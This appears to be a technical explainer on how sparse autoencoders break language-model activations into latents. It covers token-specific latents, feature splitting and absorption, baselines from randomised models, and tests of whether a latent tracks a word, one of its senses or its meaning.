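On token embeddings alone, splitting can produce at most one latent per vocabulary item, because every occurrence of a token has the same embedding. In later layers, a token's activations vary with context, so splitting can continue further, for example to a latent for "the" in mathematical text. The public GPT-2 SAEs are well below the one-per-token limit, with 24,576 latents per layer for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Only some tokens can therefore have their own latent, and which ones do depends largely on their frequency.

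This argument depends only on the loss, whatever the model represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues. The data came from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two features to find. But a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight tested up to about 7. An SAE can therefore split a latent even when the data have no finer structure.

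Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 Small, where a binary property in a sentence-completion task was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have separate roles in the model.

Larger SAEs also capture information that smaller ones miss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested this by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Adding all the latents that had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by about 10%. The paper also cites a large SAE that had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent. A narrow latent in a wide SAE may therefore be a fragment of a broader latent or something that a narrower SAE left out, and we can't tell which from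 the tokens that activate it.

### Feature absorption

Splitting replaces a general latent with narrower ones. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on certain words, and a latent for each of those words takes over its contribution. Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty. It occurs when one property always accompanies another. For example, the word "lion" always starts with L.

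Take two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, $u$ for "starts with L" and $v$ for "lion". Ignoring everything else, the model's activation is $u$ on "lamp" and $u + v$ on "lion". An SAE with one latent for each direction rebuilds "lion" by setting both to 1, which costs

$$1 + 1 = 2$$

in the L1 penalty. Now replace the second decoder vector with $d = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. Because $\sqrt{2}\,d = u + v$, this latent can rebuild "lion" alone, at a cost of

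$$\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

The reconstruction is identical, and the SAE still has two latents. The sparsity penalty falls only if the "starts with L" latent stays at zero on "lion". Its encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with $u - v$, which gives $(u - v)\cdot(u + v) = 0$ on "lion" and $(u - v)\cdot u = 1$ on "lamp". The penalty on "lamp" is 1 in both versions, so the merged version has the lower total loss.

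How much absorption reduces the sparsity penalty depends on how the SAE is trained. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, which leaves the length of the decoder vectors unrestricted, the penalty on "lion" falls from 2 to 1. It falls by the same amount if the penalty counts active latents. A TopK SAE can use the freed slot for something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in JumpReLU, L1 and TopK SAEs.

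The merged latent would look like a perfect "lion" detector. Its encoder can measure along $v$ alone, so it would fire on every "lion" and nothing else, with a precision and recall of 1 and a token entropy of zero. But its decoder vector would contain "starts with L" and "lion" equally, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. The "starts with L" latent would not fire on "lion", which would lower its recall.

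Both versions of the dictionary contain a latent for "lion", so absorption did not create it here. Absorption does, however, increase the benefit of having latents for single words. A word has fixed properties, such as its first letter, part of speech and subject matter. If a word has $m$ properties whose directions are at right angles and have unit strength, separate latents add $m$ to the sparsity penalty each time the word occurs, while one latent for all of them adds $\sqrt{m}$. For nine properties, the penalty falls from 9 to 3. The total reduction is this difference multiplied by the word's frequency, so it is greatest for common words with many properties. A latent for a word could therefore be worth having even if the model had no separate direction for that word.

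There is some evidence that a single latent can bundle several components. The work on canonical units trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first and found that about four components per latent explained 55% of the vectors' variance. Chanin and colleagues cite a similar analysis that broke an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Shi and colleagues note that the 55% result is based only on the SAE's weights, with no test of activations or interventions, so it doesn't show that the model uses those parts separately.

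#### The "short" latent

The best-documented case in a real model comes from an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognise tokens that start with S, then looked for latents that fired on the same tokens. Latent 6510 matched well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could name its first letter. Instead, latent 1085 fired, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

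The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as 6510 does on other words, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

Chanin and colleagues then removed latent 1085's contribution while the model was naming the first letter of "short". The logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters fell by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the latent's first-letter component, which an observer would not have guessed from the activating tokens alone.

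This is one latent in one SAE, so to estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the first-letter latents missed, and checked whether a single other latent was responsible. Average rates reached about 0.35 and rose with both width and sparsity. They consider this an underestimate because it excludes cases where several latents are jointly responsible or the first-letter latent still fires weakly. Shi and colleagues point out that the method depends on hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. It also covers only spelling, and it stops working from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards, where attention has already moved the first-letter information to another position.

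#### Partial absorption

Absorption can also be incomplete. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. In a setup where the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 1.00 when that feature occurred alone but at only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. If the general feature was somewhat weaker than usual, the latent didn't fire at all. They attribute this to the specific latent adding a fixed amount of the general feature, which leaves the general latent to supply the rest. Some of the weak activations in real SAEs may arise in the same way.

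Absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When the general feature was present in 95% of the specific feature's occurrences, the general latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. Absorption may therefore affect words that usually, but not always, have a given property.

#### Is absorption optimal?

Chanin and colleagues prove that, within a limited set of dictionaries, the absorbing ones have a lower loss, but they don't prove that the best dictionary overall would absorb. Dorrell derives a more general result, that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only while another is firing, unless their decoder vectors point in the same direction. Latents for "dog" and "labrador" break this rule if "dog" fires on every labrador. Splitting "dog" into breeds satisfies the rule, and so does absorption, which turns "dog" into "dog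 but not labrador".

Dorrell checked a pairwise version of the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used in training. Language is full of such hierarchies, so their absence from the latents suggests that the objective removes them. The theory assumes that each vector receives the best possible set of activations, which a real encoder may not achieve. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses training more directly. It shows that hierarchies create partial minima, points where training can settle, with the absorption pattern.

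### Stable cues and varied content

Absorption requires one property to imply another. Ma and colleagues identify a different effect of the sparsity penalty, which can appear without any hierarchy. They were studying text that contains step-by-step reasoning, where a word such as "wait" may recur while the reasoning itself takes many forms. In their model, an activation has a stable part and a varied part:

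$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ is the cue, which appears with the same strength $a$ every time. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, all at right angles to $v_1$ and to each other. Each component of $g$ follows a normal distribution with variance $1/n$, so the expected squared length of $g$ is 1 whatever the value of $n$. The dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each direction, and the activations $z$ minimise

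$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions. Because the directions are at right angles, each latent can be solved separately. The solution moves every component towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

Let $\lambda = 0.5$ and $a = b = 1$, so the amount subtracted is 0.25. The cue keeps 0.75 of its amplitude. The varied part has the same expected energy (squared length) as the cue, but it is spread over many small components. With 16 directions, the typical component size is 0.25, which is exactly the cut-off. With 100 directions, it is 0.1, and nearly all components disappear.

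The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part survives. If $\phi$ is the standard normal density, the expected recovered energy is at most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(s)}{s}, \qquad s = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

The bound is 0.48 for 16 directions ($s = 1$) and 0.014 for 100 directions ($s = 2.5$). It is loose, since the exact formula in the proof gives about 0.15 and 0.0024, respectively. The cue keeps 56% of its energy in both cases.

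The current token fits the role of the cue well because its embedding is the same at every occurrence, while the contribution of context varies. On this account, an SAE would represent the token and lose much of the context, even if the model represented both equally strongly.

The result depends on how the context varies. In the theorem, every occurrence has a little of all 100 directions. If each occurrence instead had just one of the 100 at full strength, that component would keep 0.75 of its amplitude, like the cue, even though the content would be just as diverse across the data set. The penalty therefore suppresses content that is spread thinly within each activation, and diversity across the data set isn't enough to cause this. SAEs are based on the assumption that features are sparse, which is closer to the second case. The theorem doesn't establish which case real activations resemble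 more, so it remains unclear how far the result applies to them.

The theory also leaves out much of SAE training. It assumes that the dictionary is given in advance, that its directions don't overlap, and that activations can be negative, whereas real SAEs learn many overlapping directions and allow only non-negative activations. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation and test its implications experimentally.

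They prove a similar result for TopK, but that bound is weaker at realistic sizes. With $K$ active latents, the recovered share of the varied part is at most

$$\frac{K}{n}\bigl(2\ln(2n) + 2\bigr).$$

GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so at most 767 are left for varied content. Dooms and Wilhelm used 30 active latents in one set of their SAEs. With that number, the bound is about 65%, which would allow an SAE to keep most of the context.

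### Causes in the model and causes in the SAE

The imbalance between common and rare tokens comes from the training text, so a different text would produce latents for different words. Splitting and the suppression of thinly spread content come from the training objective, while the persistence of the current token in the residual stream is a property of the model. Absorption depends on both the objective and the model. The sparsity penalty favors merging a direction such as "starts with S" into the latents for certain words, but only because that direction always accompanies those words in the model's activations.

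A single-token latent is therefore reasonable evidence that the activations on that token are distinctive and occur often enough for SAE training to give them a latent. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a separate component for the word, because the latent could equally combine several properties that the model handles individually, or represent only part of a broader feature.

Tokenized SAEs also provide evidence that token identity is present in the activations rather than being an artefact. Their lookup table replaces the token-specific latents by adding the vector $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ to every reconstruction, and this improves the reconstructions. If the activations in layer 8 contained no information about the current token, the best table would have the same entry for every token and would be no better than the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$.

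To test whether later layers use the information in single-token latents, Cho and colleagues removed these latents and found statistically significant effects on the model's output in 178 of the 208 layers they tested. The equivalent experiment for a tokenized SAE would subtract a token's table entry from the model's activation and measure how much its predictions worsen.

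## Comparing with models that have learned nothing

Since SAE training favours token-specific latents, some of them might appear regardless of what the model has learned. Researchers can check this with a null comparison, which repeats an analysis on a system that lacks the property of interest. For example, a transformer with random weights has learned no function for the word "papers". If an SAE trained on its activations still produces a latent for "papers", then finding such a latent in a trained model is not evidence of a function on its own. The evidence would have to come from a difference between the two models, such as in how the latent affects the output.

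### Randomising the language model

Heap and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a version with random numbers in place of all the weights, including the embeddings, but with the same mean and variance as in each trained matrix
- a version with random weights that keeps the trained embeddings and unembedding
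- the model at "step 0", before any training
- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding at every occurrence of a token, so that no token has a consistent embedding

The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per position and 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each one. The same model then tested the explanations in a task called fuzzing. It received passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge which of the marked tokens had activated the latent. The score (AUROC) is the probability that the model ranks a token that activated the latent above one that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

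In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M. The pattern held with wider and narrower SAEs on Pythia-160M, and with ten times as much SAE training text on two of the models. Explanation scores also depended little on SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, a very small SAE with 4 active latents per position reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, but its explanation scores were similar.

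The control keeps every trained layer, yet its latents are nearly impossible to explain. High scores therefore seem to depend more on each token having a consistent embedding than on the layers having learned anything. But the control feeds the trained layers meaningless input, which prevents their normal computation, so it can't show how much they usually contribute.

### Narrow latents raise the average score

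Token entropy showed a difference that the explanation scores had not. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, whose latents concentrated on one or a few tokens even in late layers. It was high across all layers in the control.

The example latents from Pythia-6.9B illustrate low entropy. At step 0, the strongest examples for a latent in layer 12 were all on the word "trainers", which referred to tennis coaches, medical training devices and running shoes. In the fully randomised model, a latent in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These networks had learned nothing about what the words mean, but their SAEs still produced latents that looked like word detectors.

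Latents that respond to only a few tokens are easy to describe. If the explanation is "the word 'trainers'", a grader can check each marked token by its spelling and ignore the rest of the passage. A latent for a theme needs an explanation that also covers wordings the explainer has never seen. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues found that latents with lower entropy tended to have higher explanation scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. A single description could predict when these latents fired, even though they fired on many different tokens. They are the best sign in this experiment that training added something.

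An average score can hide the effect of single-token latents. Suppose these latents score 0.95 in both models, while other latents score 0.75 in the trained model and 0.65 in the random one. If single-token latents make up 30% of the trained model's SAE and 70% of the random model's, the averages are 0.81 and 0.86. The random model has the higher average, although its latents score no higher in either group.

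Some single-token latents, however, get poor explanations. The Llama model described the "Stark" latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A low score can therefore result from a poor explanation of a very simple latent.

Most of the single-token latents that Cho and colleagues found in their survey of GPT-2 Small come from the layer 0 SAE, which takes the residual stream before the first block as input. Randomising every block while keeping the embeddings would not change that input, so all of these latents would remain. They may reflect what the model learned about words in its embeddings, but they can't be evidence of anything its layers learned.

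### Differences in the effect on the output

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made an earlier comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using SAEs trained on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They made the random version of the transformer by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. The SAE trained on this version again produced many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature".

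Heap and colleagues cite this work as a case where explanation scores did separate a trained model from a random one. The scores did differ, but the random model had the higher median on the standard test, which is to predict a latent's activations from its explanation. Bricken and colleagues traced this to the random model's single-token latents, which outnumbered the trained model's and responded only to their token even at the weakest activations. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the random model's scored about as well as ordinary neurons.

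The trained model did better when the test involved the latents' effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues gave the language model Claude each explanation and asked which tokens the latent would make more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50% (chance) for the random model's latents. A human rater who did not know which model each latent came from also preferred the trained model's latents, partly because the rating included effects on the output.

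Checking whether a latent promotes tokens that belong in the kind of text where it fires is a better test of learning, because SAE training uses only the activations, not the weights that come after them. Any match must therefore come from the model.

In GPT-2, a latent that promotes its own token is only weak evidence of a learned function, because the model uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. A decoder vector that points along a word's embedding therefore tends to promote that word, whatever the layers in between do. Most single-token latents in the survey by Cho and colleagues promote their own token. The apostrophe latent is more informative because it promotes a different token, "s".

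### What a random network preserves

An SAE that finds a latent for "papers" in a random network may be describing that network correctly. The embedding of "papers" enters the residual stream wherever the word occurs, and random layers add to it without systematically removing it. The network therefore represents the current token, although it has not learned to use that information.

Heap and colleagues give a simple version of this argument. Let $z$ be a list of features, most of them zero, and let the activation be $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

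$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same sparse list $z$ now appears along new directions, so an SAE may still be able to find it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which may increase the apparent sparsity. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed both sparse and unstructured data through untrained two-layer networks, and SAEs could reconstruct both sets of outputs with about the same sparsity. They leave open whether the results in transformers arise because the networks preserve sparsity in the data or because they amplify it.

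Random networks don't do this well on every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way most words are. If so, we should expect a random network to look most like a trained one for single words.

### Randomising the autoencoder

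Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and limited what the SAE could learn. They tested three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
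- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The table gives results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of positions, here an average of 160 per position. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text, and chance is 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

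| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines do surprisingly well, but across two SAE types and three model layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the fully trained SAE. These two scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes that close on both tests.

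The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A decoder vector of length 1 can keep a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and still have a component of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

along any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even a small component can matter to the model, as the first-letter component of the "short" latent did. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot about the model's features. Stricter limits did reduce the scores, but not by much. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64.

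Explanation scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The score is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at using an explanation to predict which of 100 passages activated a latent. It depends on when the latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for selectivity, and about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7, where chance is 0.5. In an SAE of this size, that would be roughly 22,000 latents that have a passable description but fire according to a random direction. The score doesn't measure how few tokens a latent responds to, so it is unclear how many of these latents are token-specific.

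Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This suggests that a latent for a common token is more likely to match a real feature than a latent for a rare one. But the artificial features occurred independently of each other, so the data had none of the hierarchies that cause absorption.

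### Choosing a baseline for one latent

Averages over a whole SAE can't establish what a single latent shows, and the right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether a latent's narrowness reflects something the layers learned, a researcher can randomise the model's blocks while keeping its embeddings, then train a second SAE in the same way on the same layer. If many latents in the second SAE are equally narrow, with similar precision and recall, for words of similar frequency, the embeddings and the SAE are enough to explain the narrowness.

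A random network doesn't help test claims about function. Heap and colleagues point out that its predictions are very poor whether it runs on the original activations or on the SAE's reconstruction, so there is no performance for a latent to support. The baseline must come from the trained model instead. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes such a baseline for a small network that forecasts volatility in financial markets. The paper compares the effect of intervening on one latent with that of intervening on randomly chosen latents, and gives confidence intervals for both.

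A single-token latent should be compared with latents that fire on the same occurrences of the token and with similar strength, because removing any large component from an activation is likely to change the output somewhat.

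## Testing whether a latent tracks a word or its meaning

A latent that fires on the word "bank" may respond to the word itself, to the word in one of its senses, or to the idea of a lender in any wording. Counting the tokens it fires on can't distinguish these possibilities, because in ordinary text a word and its usual meaning nearly always occur together. Telling them apart requires testing the latent on text that uses the same word in different senses and text that expresses the same sense in different words, including translations.

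### An example with "bank" and "lender"

The table gives invented results for three latents. Each percentage is the share of test sentences in which the latent fires on the word shown.

| Word tested | Word latent | Sense latent | Meaning latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" (the business) | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| "bank" (of a river) | 97% | 4% | 3% |
| "lender" | 1% | 2% | 91% |
| "banque" (French for the business) | 1% | 2% | 88% |
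| "dividend" | 0% | 1% | 3% |

The river sentences distinguish the word latent from the sense latent, and "lender" and "banque" distinguish the sense latent from the meaning latent. "Dividend" is a control for a latent that responds to financial text in general, which would fire on "dividend" as well as on "bank", "lender" and "banque".

Ordinary text would barely distinguish the three latents. Suppose an English sample uses "bank" 1,000 times for the business and 50 times for the side of a river, and uses "lender" 60 times. At the rates in the table, at least 94% of each latent's activations on these words fall on "bank", and each latent fires on at least 90% of the uses of "bank". All three would look like good detectors of the word. The evidence that distinguishes them comes from the 110 rarer cases, so researchers usually have to search for such sentences or write them.

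In the test sentences, the clue to the word's sense must come before the word, because the model processes text from left to right. "They tied the boat to the bank" works, but "the bank of the river" does not. A latent that fires on "bank" whenever financial words come before it would look like a sense latent in most sentences, even though it tracks the topic. A sentence like "After paying off her mortgage, she went fishing from the bank" can reveal this, because the earlier words are financial but "bank" means the side of a river.

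### Overstated descriptions

Automated explanations often go beyond what the activating examples support. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of latent 22582 in the layer 0 SAE for GPT-2 Small. The one generated by GPT-4o-mini is "occurrences of the word 'single,'" while the one generated by GPT-3.5 adds that the word is followed by a number "indicating emphasis or repetition".

We can reject the longer description without an experiment, because the input to this SAE contains only the current token and its position. The latent can't depend on a later number or on whether the writer is being emphatic. It also can't distinguish "a single mistake" from "a hit single", because the token is the same in both.

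The logit lens can also mislead, because a latent doesn't necessarily fire on the tokens it promotes. Latent 22582 most strongly promotes forms of "single", followed by "lone", "solitary" and "singular", but "multi" and "double" are also in the top ten. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so a decoder vector close to the embedding of "single" will also promote words with similar embeddings. The list therefore doesn't show that the latent fires on "lone" or represents the idea of being alone. A researcher could check which tokens it fires on by running each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens through the SAE, which would cover nearly every input that this latent can receive.

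Latent 4107 in a layer 28 SAE for Gemma-2-9B is harder to describe, because by this layer attention has brought in a lot of context. Neuronpedia lists three descriptions from three language models:

- "phrases indicating singular and unique entities or events"
- "'Single' or 'one' related words"
- "single stage, single shot"

All three explanations are possible at this depth, but they predict different results. If the latent tracks uniqueness, it should fire on "the only survivor". If it tracks the words "single" and "one", it should fire on "one hundred people" but not on "the only survivor". If it tracks phrases such as "single shot", it should fire on neither. The latent also promotes the Russian token "одно", which means "one" or, as a prefix, "single-". This is evidence about the latent's output, so the researcher would still need to test whether it fires in Russian text.

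Latent 4107's firing rate is evidence against the narrowest description, that it responds only to the word "single". It is active on 0.331% of tokens, compared with 0.028% for latent 22582. If latent 22582 catches most occurrences of "single", and the word is about as common in the text used for Gemma, then latent 4107 fires about 12 times as often as the word occurs, so most of its activations must be on other tokens.

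### One token in a particular context

Bricken and colleagues made an early attempt to measure both precision and recall, which they called specificity and sensitivity, in their 2023 work on a one-layer transformer. They chose four latents for contexts that a simple program can recognise by their characters: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

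Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was active. This share rose from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5. The correlation between the latent and the program's label, which reflects both false positives and false negatives, was 0.74. The latent also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so it seems to track the writing system rather than a language or a meaning.

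Low recall or a low correlation can result from the description or the test set rather than from a gap in the SAE. In a random sample of text, the Arabic latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), but another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. For base64 the correlation was only 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mostly to their program, because it also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE has a separate latent.

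They also found many latents for one token in a particular context, like the sense latent in the "bank" example. In one of their larger dictionaries, more than 100 latents responded mainly to "the" in different kinds of text. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words such as "denominator". In a wider dictionary, a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". These latents respond to almost the same tokens but promote different words.

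Their smallest dictionaries had latents that seemed to fire on every instance of a single token, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits the word. This puzzled them, because the model can predict what usually follows a token without using its MLP layer. In wider dictionaries they found many latents for "P", each of which fired in a different context and affected the output differently. They concluded that the smallest dictionaries had merged these latents into one.

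The same thing happens to whole words in larger models. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent for Gemma 2 9B that fires on both baked cookies and browser cookies. Another SAE, trained with a penalty designed to produce simpler latents, had separate latents for the two senses. An SAE receives only the model's activations, so the activations must have distinguished the senses. If a latent fires on every sense of a word, the SAE may therefore have merged senses that the model distinguishes.

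### Words with several senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests this across many words, using 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context data set. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one pair, for example, "space" means outer space in one sentence and a gap between someone's teeth in the other. Each shared word is a single token in GPT-2 Small.

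For each sentence, they recorded which latent was most active on the shared word. Ideally, this top latent would be the same across sentences exactly when the word's meaning is the same. The table shows how often the sentences had the same top latent in each of three public SAEs. The last column was calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
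| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

In GPT-2 Small, the top latent depended partly on meaning, but it stayed the same in most pairs where the meaning changed. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two kinds of pair was only four percentage points, or about 1.5 standard errors with 556 pairs of each kind. This is very little evidence that the top latent depended on meaning.

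The SAEs may still have latents for senses despite these results, because the test looks only at the most active latent. For "space", that latent might represent the word while a weaker one represents astronomy, and the test would count this as a failure. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also give examples where the top latent fits the sense. In one of their own SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the top latent for outer space promotes "flight" and "gravity", while the one for the gap between teeth promotes "Layout" and "occupied".

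They also report that deeper layers separate senses better, starting around layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. This is plausible, because attention has had more opportunities to bring in context. But their evidence is specificity, which they define as the share of different-meaning pairs where the top latent changed. Any change counts as a success, and they calculate that latents firing at random would score almost 1. Their standard ReLU SAE kept the same top latent in 90% of same-meaning pairs at layer 4 but only 81% at layer 6. Overall accuracy was also lower at layer 6 for four of the five dictionary widths they tested. Some of the increase in specificity may therefore come from top latents that change between sentences for reasons unrelated to meaning.

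The sentence pairs always share a word, so this method can distinguish a word latent from a sense latent but not a sense latent from a meaning latent. The second distinction requires sentences that express the same meaning in different words.

### Texts that should activate a latent

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether latents fire on new texts that resemble their activating examples. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 of these examples and asked it for ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They didn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description couldn't lower the score.

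The main analysis covered 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, a latent that actually fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore have scored low by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the 23 scores of 0.2 or less.

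Human raters also checked whether the generated texts resembled the latents' real examples. They rated 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent, along with real activating texts, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. So most of the texts that failed to activate a latent were ones a reader would expect to activate it.

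Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. This fits the finding that latents split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries, since a narrower latent fires on fewer of the texts that resemble its examples. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, including those that stopped firing when the examples were cut to ten tokens on either side. The results therefore largely leave out the latents that depend most on distant context.

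High sensitivity is not evidence that a latent tracks meaning. One illustration of the method is a latent for watermelon, and the generated texts use the word "watermelon". A latent that responded only to that word would get a perfect score. A researcher could adapt the method by asking for one set of texts that express the same meaning without the word, and another that use the word in a different sense.

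*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many latents represent something more abstract than wording. The study randomly sampled 1,000 latents from an SAE for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating texts shared a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. Only 17.2% passed. Latents with no clear pattern also fail, so the rest are not all word detectors. The test may also be too strict on latents that track one sense of a word. If a latent responds to "bank" only in the financial sense, its ten examples all contain "bank", so the word alone would seem to explain them. Only sentences about river banks would show that the latent doesn't respond to every use of the word.

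### The same meaning in different languages

Translation is a strong test of meaning because a sentence and its translation often share no tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They studied the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers. Researchers interpret its units in much the same way as SAE latents.

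Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 units as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were important enough to appear in every language's simplified diagram of the computation. Units active in several languages may therefore matter more in some than in others.

Some of the units they studied seemed to fire only on the word "small" or "hot". On the English prompt, they identified a group of units for the temperature aspect of "hot". When they switched these on in place of the size units at "small", "petit" and "小", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language each time. A histogram of the units' activations on English text would not have shown that their effect carries over to French and Chinese.

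Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which units fired anywhere in each version. The overlap between a paragraph and its translation, relative to that between unrelated paragraphs, was greatest in the middle layers. Units in the earliest and latest layers were much more language-specific. Sharing also varies by model, and Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its units between languages that a smaller model does. A failed translation test in an early layer or a small model is therefore unsurprising, and is little evidence about whether a later layer represents the meaning.

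### Dismissing a latent too quickly

A latent that fires on few tokens is not necessarily trivial, since it may represent context that has little to do with the tokens themselves.

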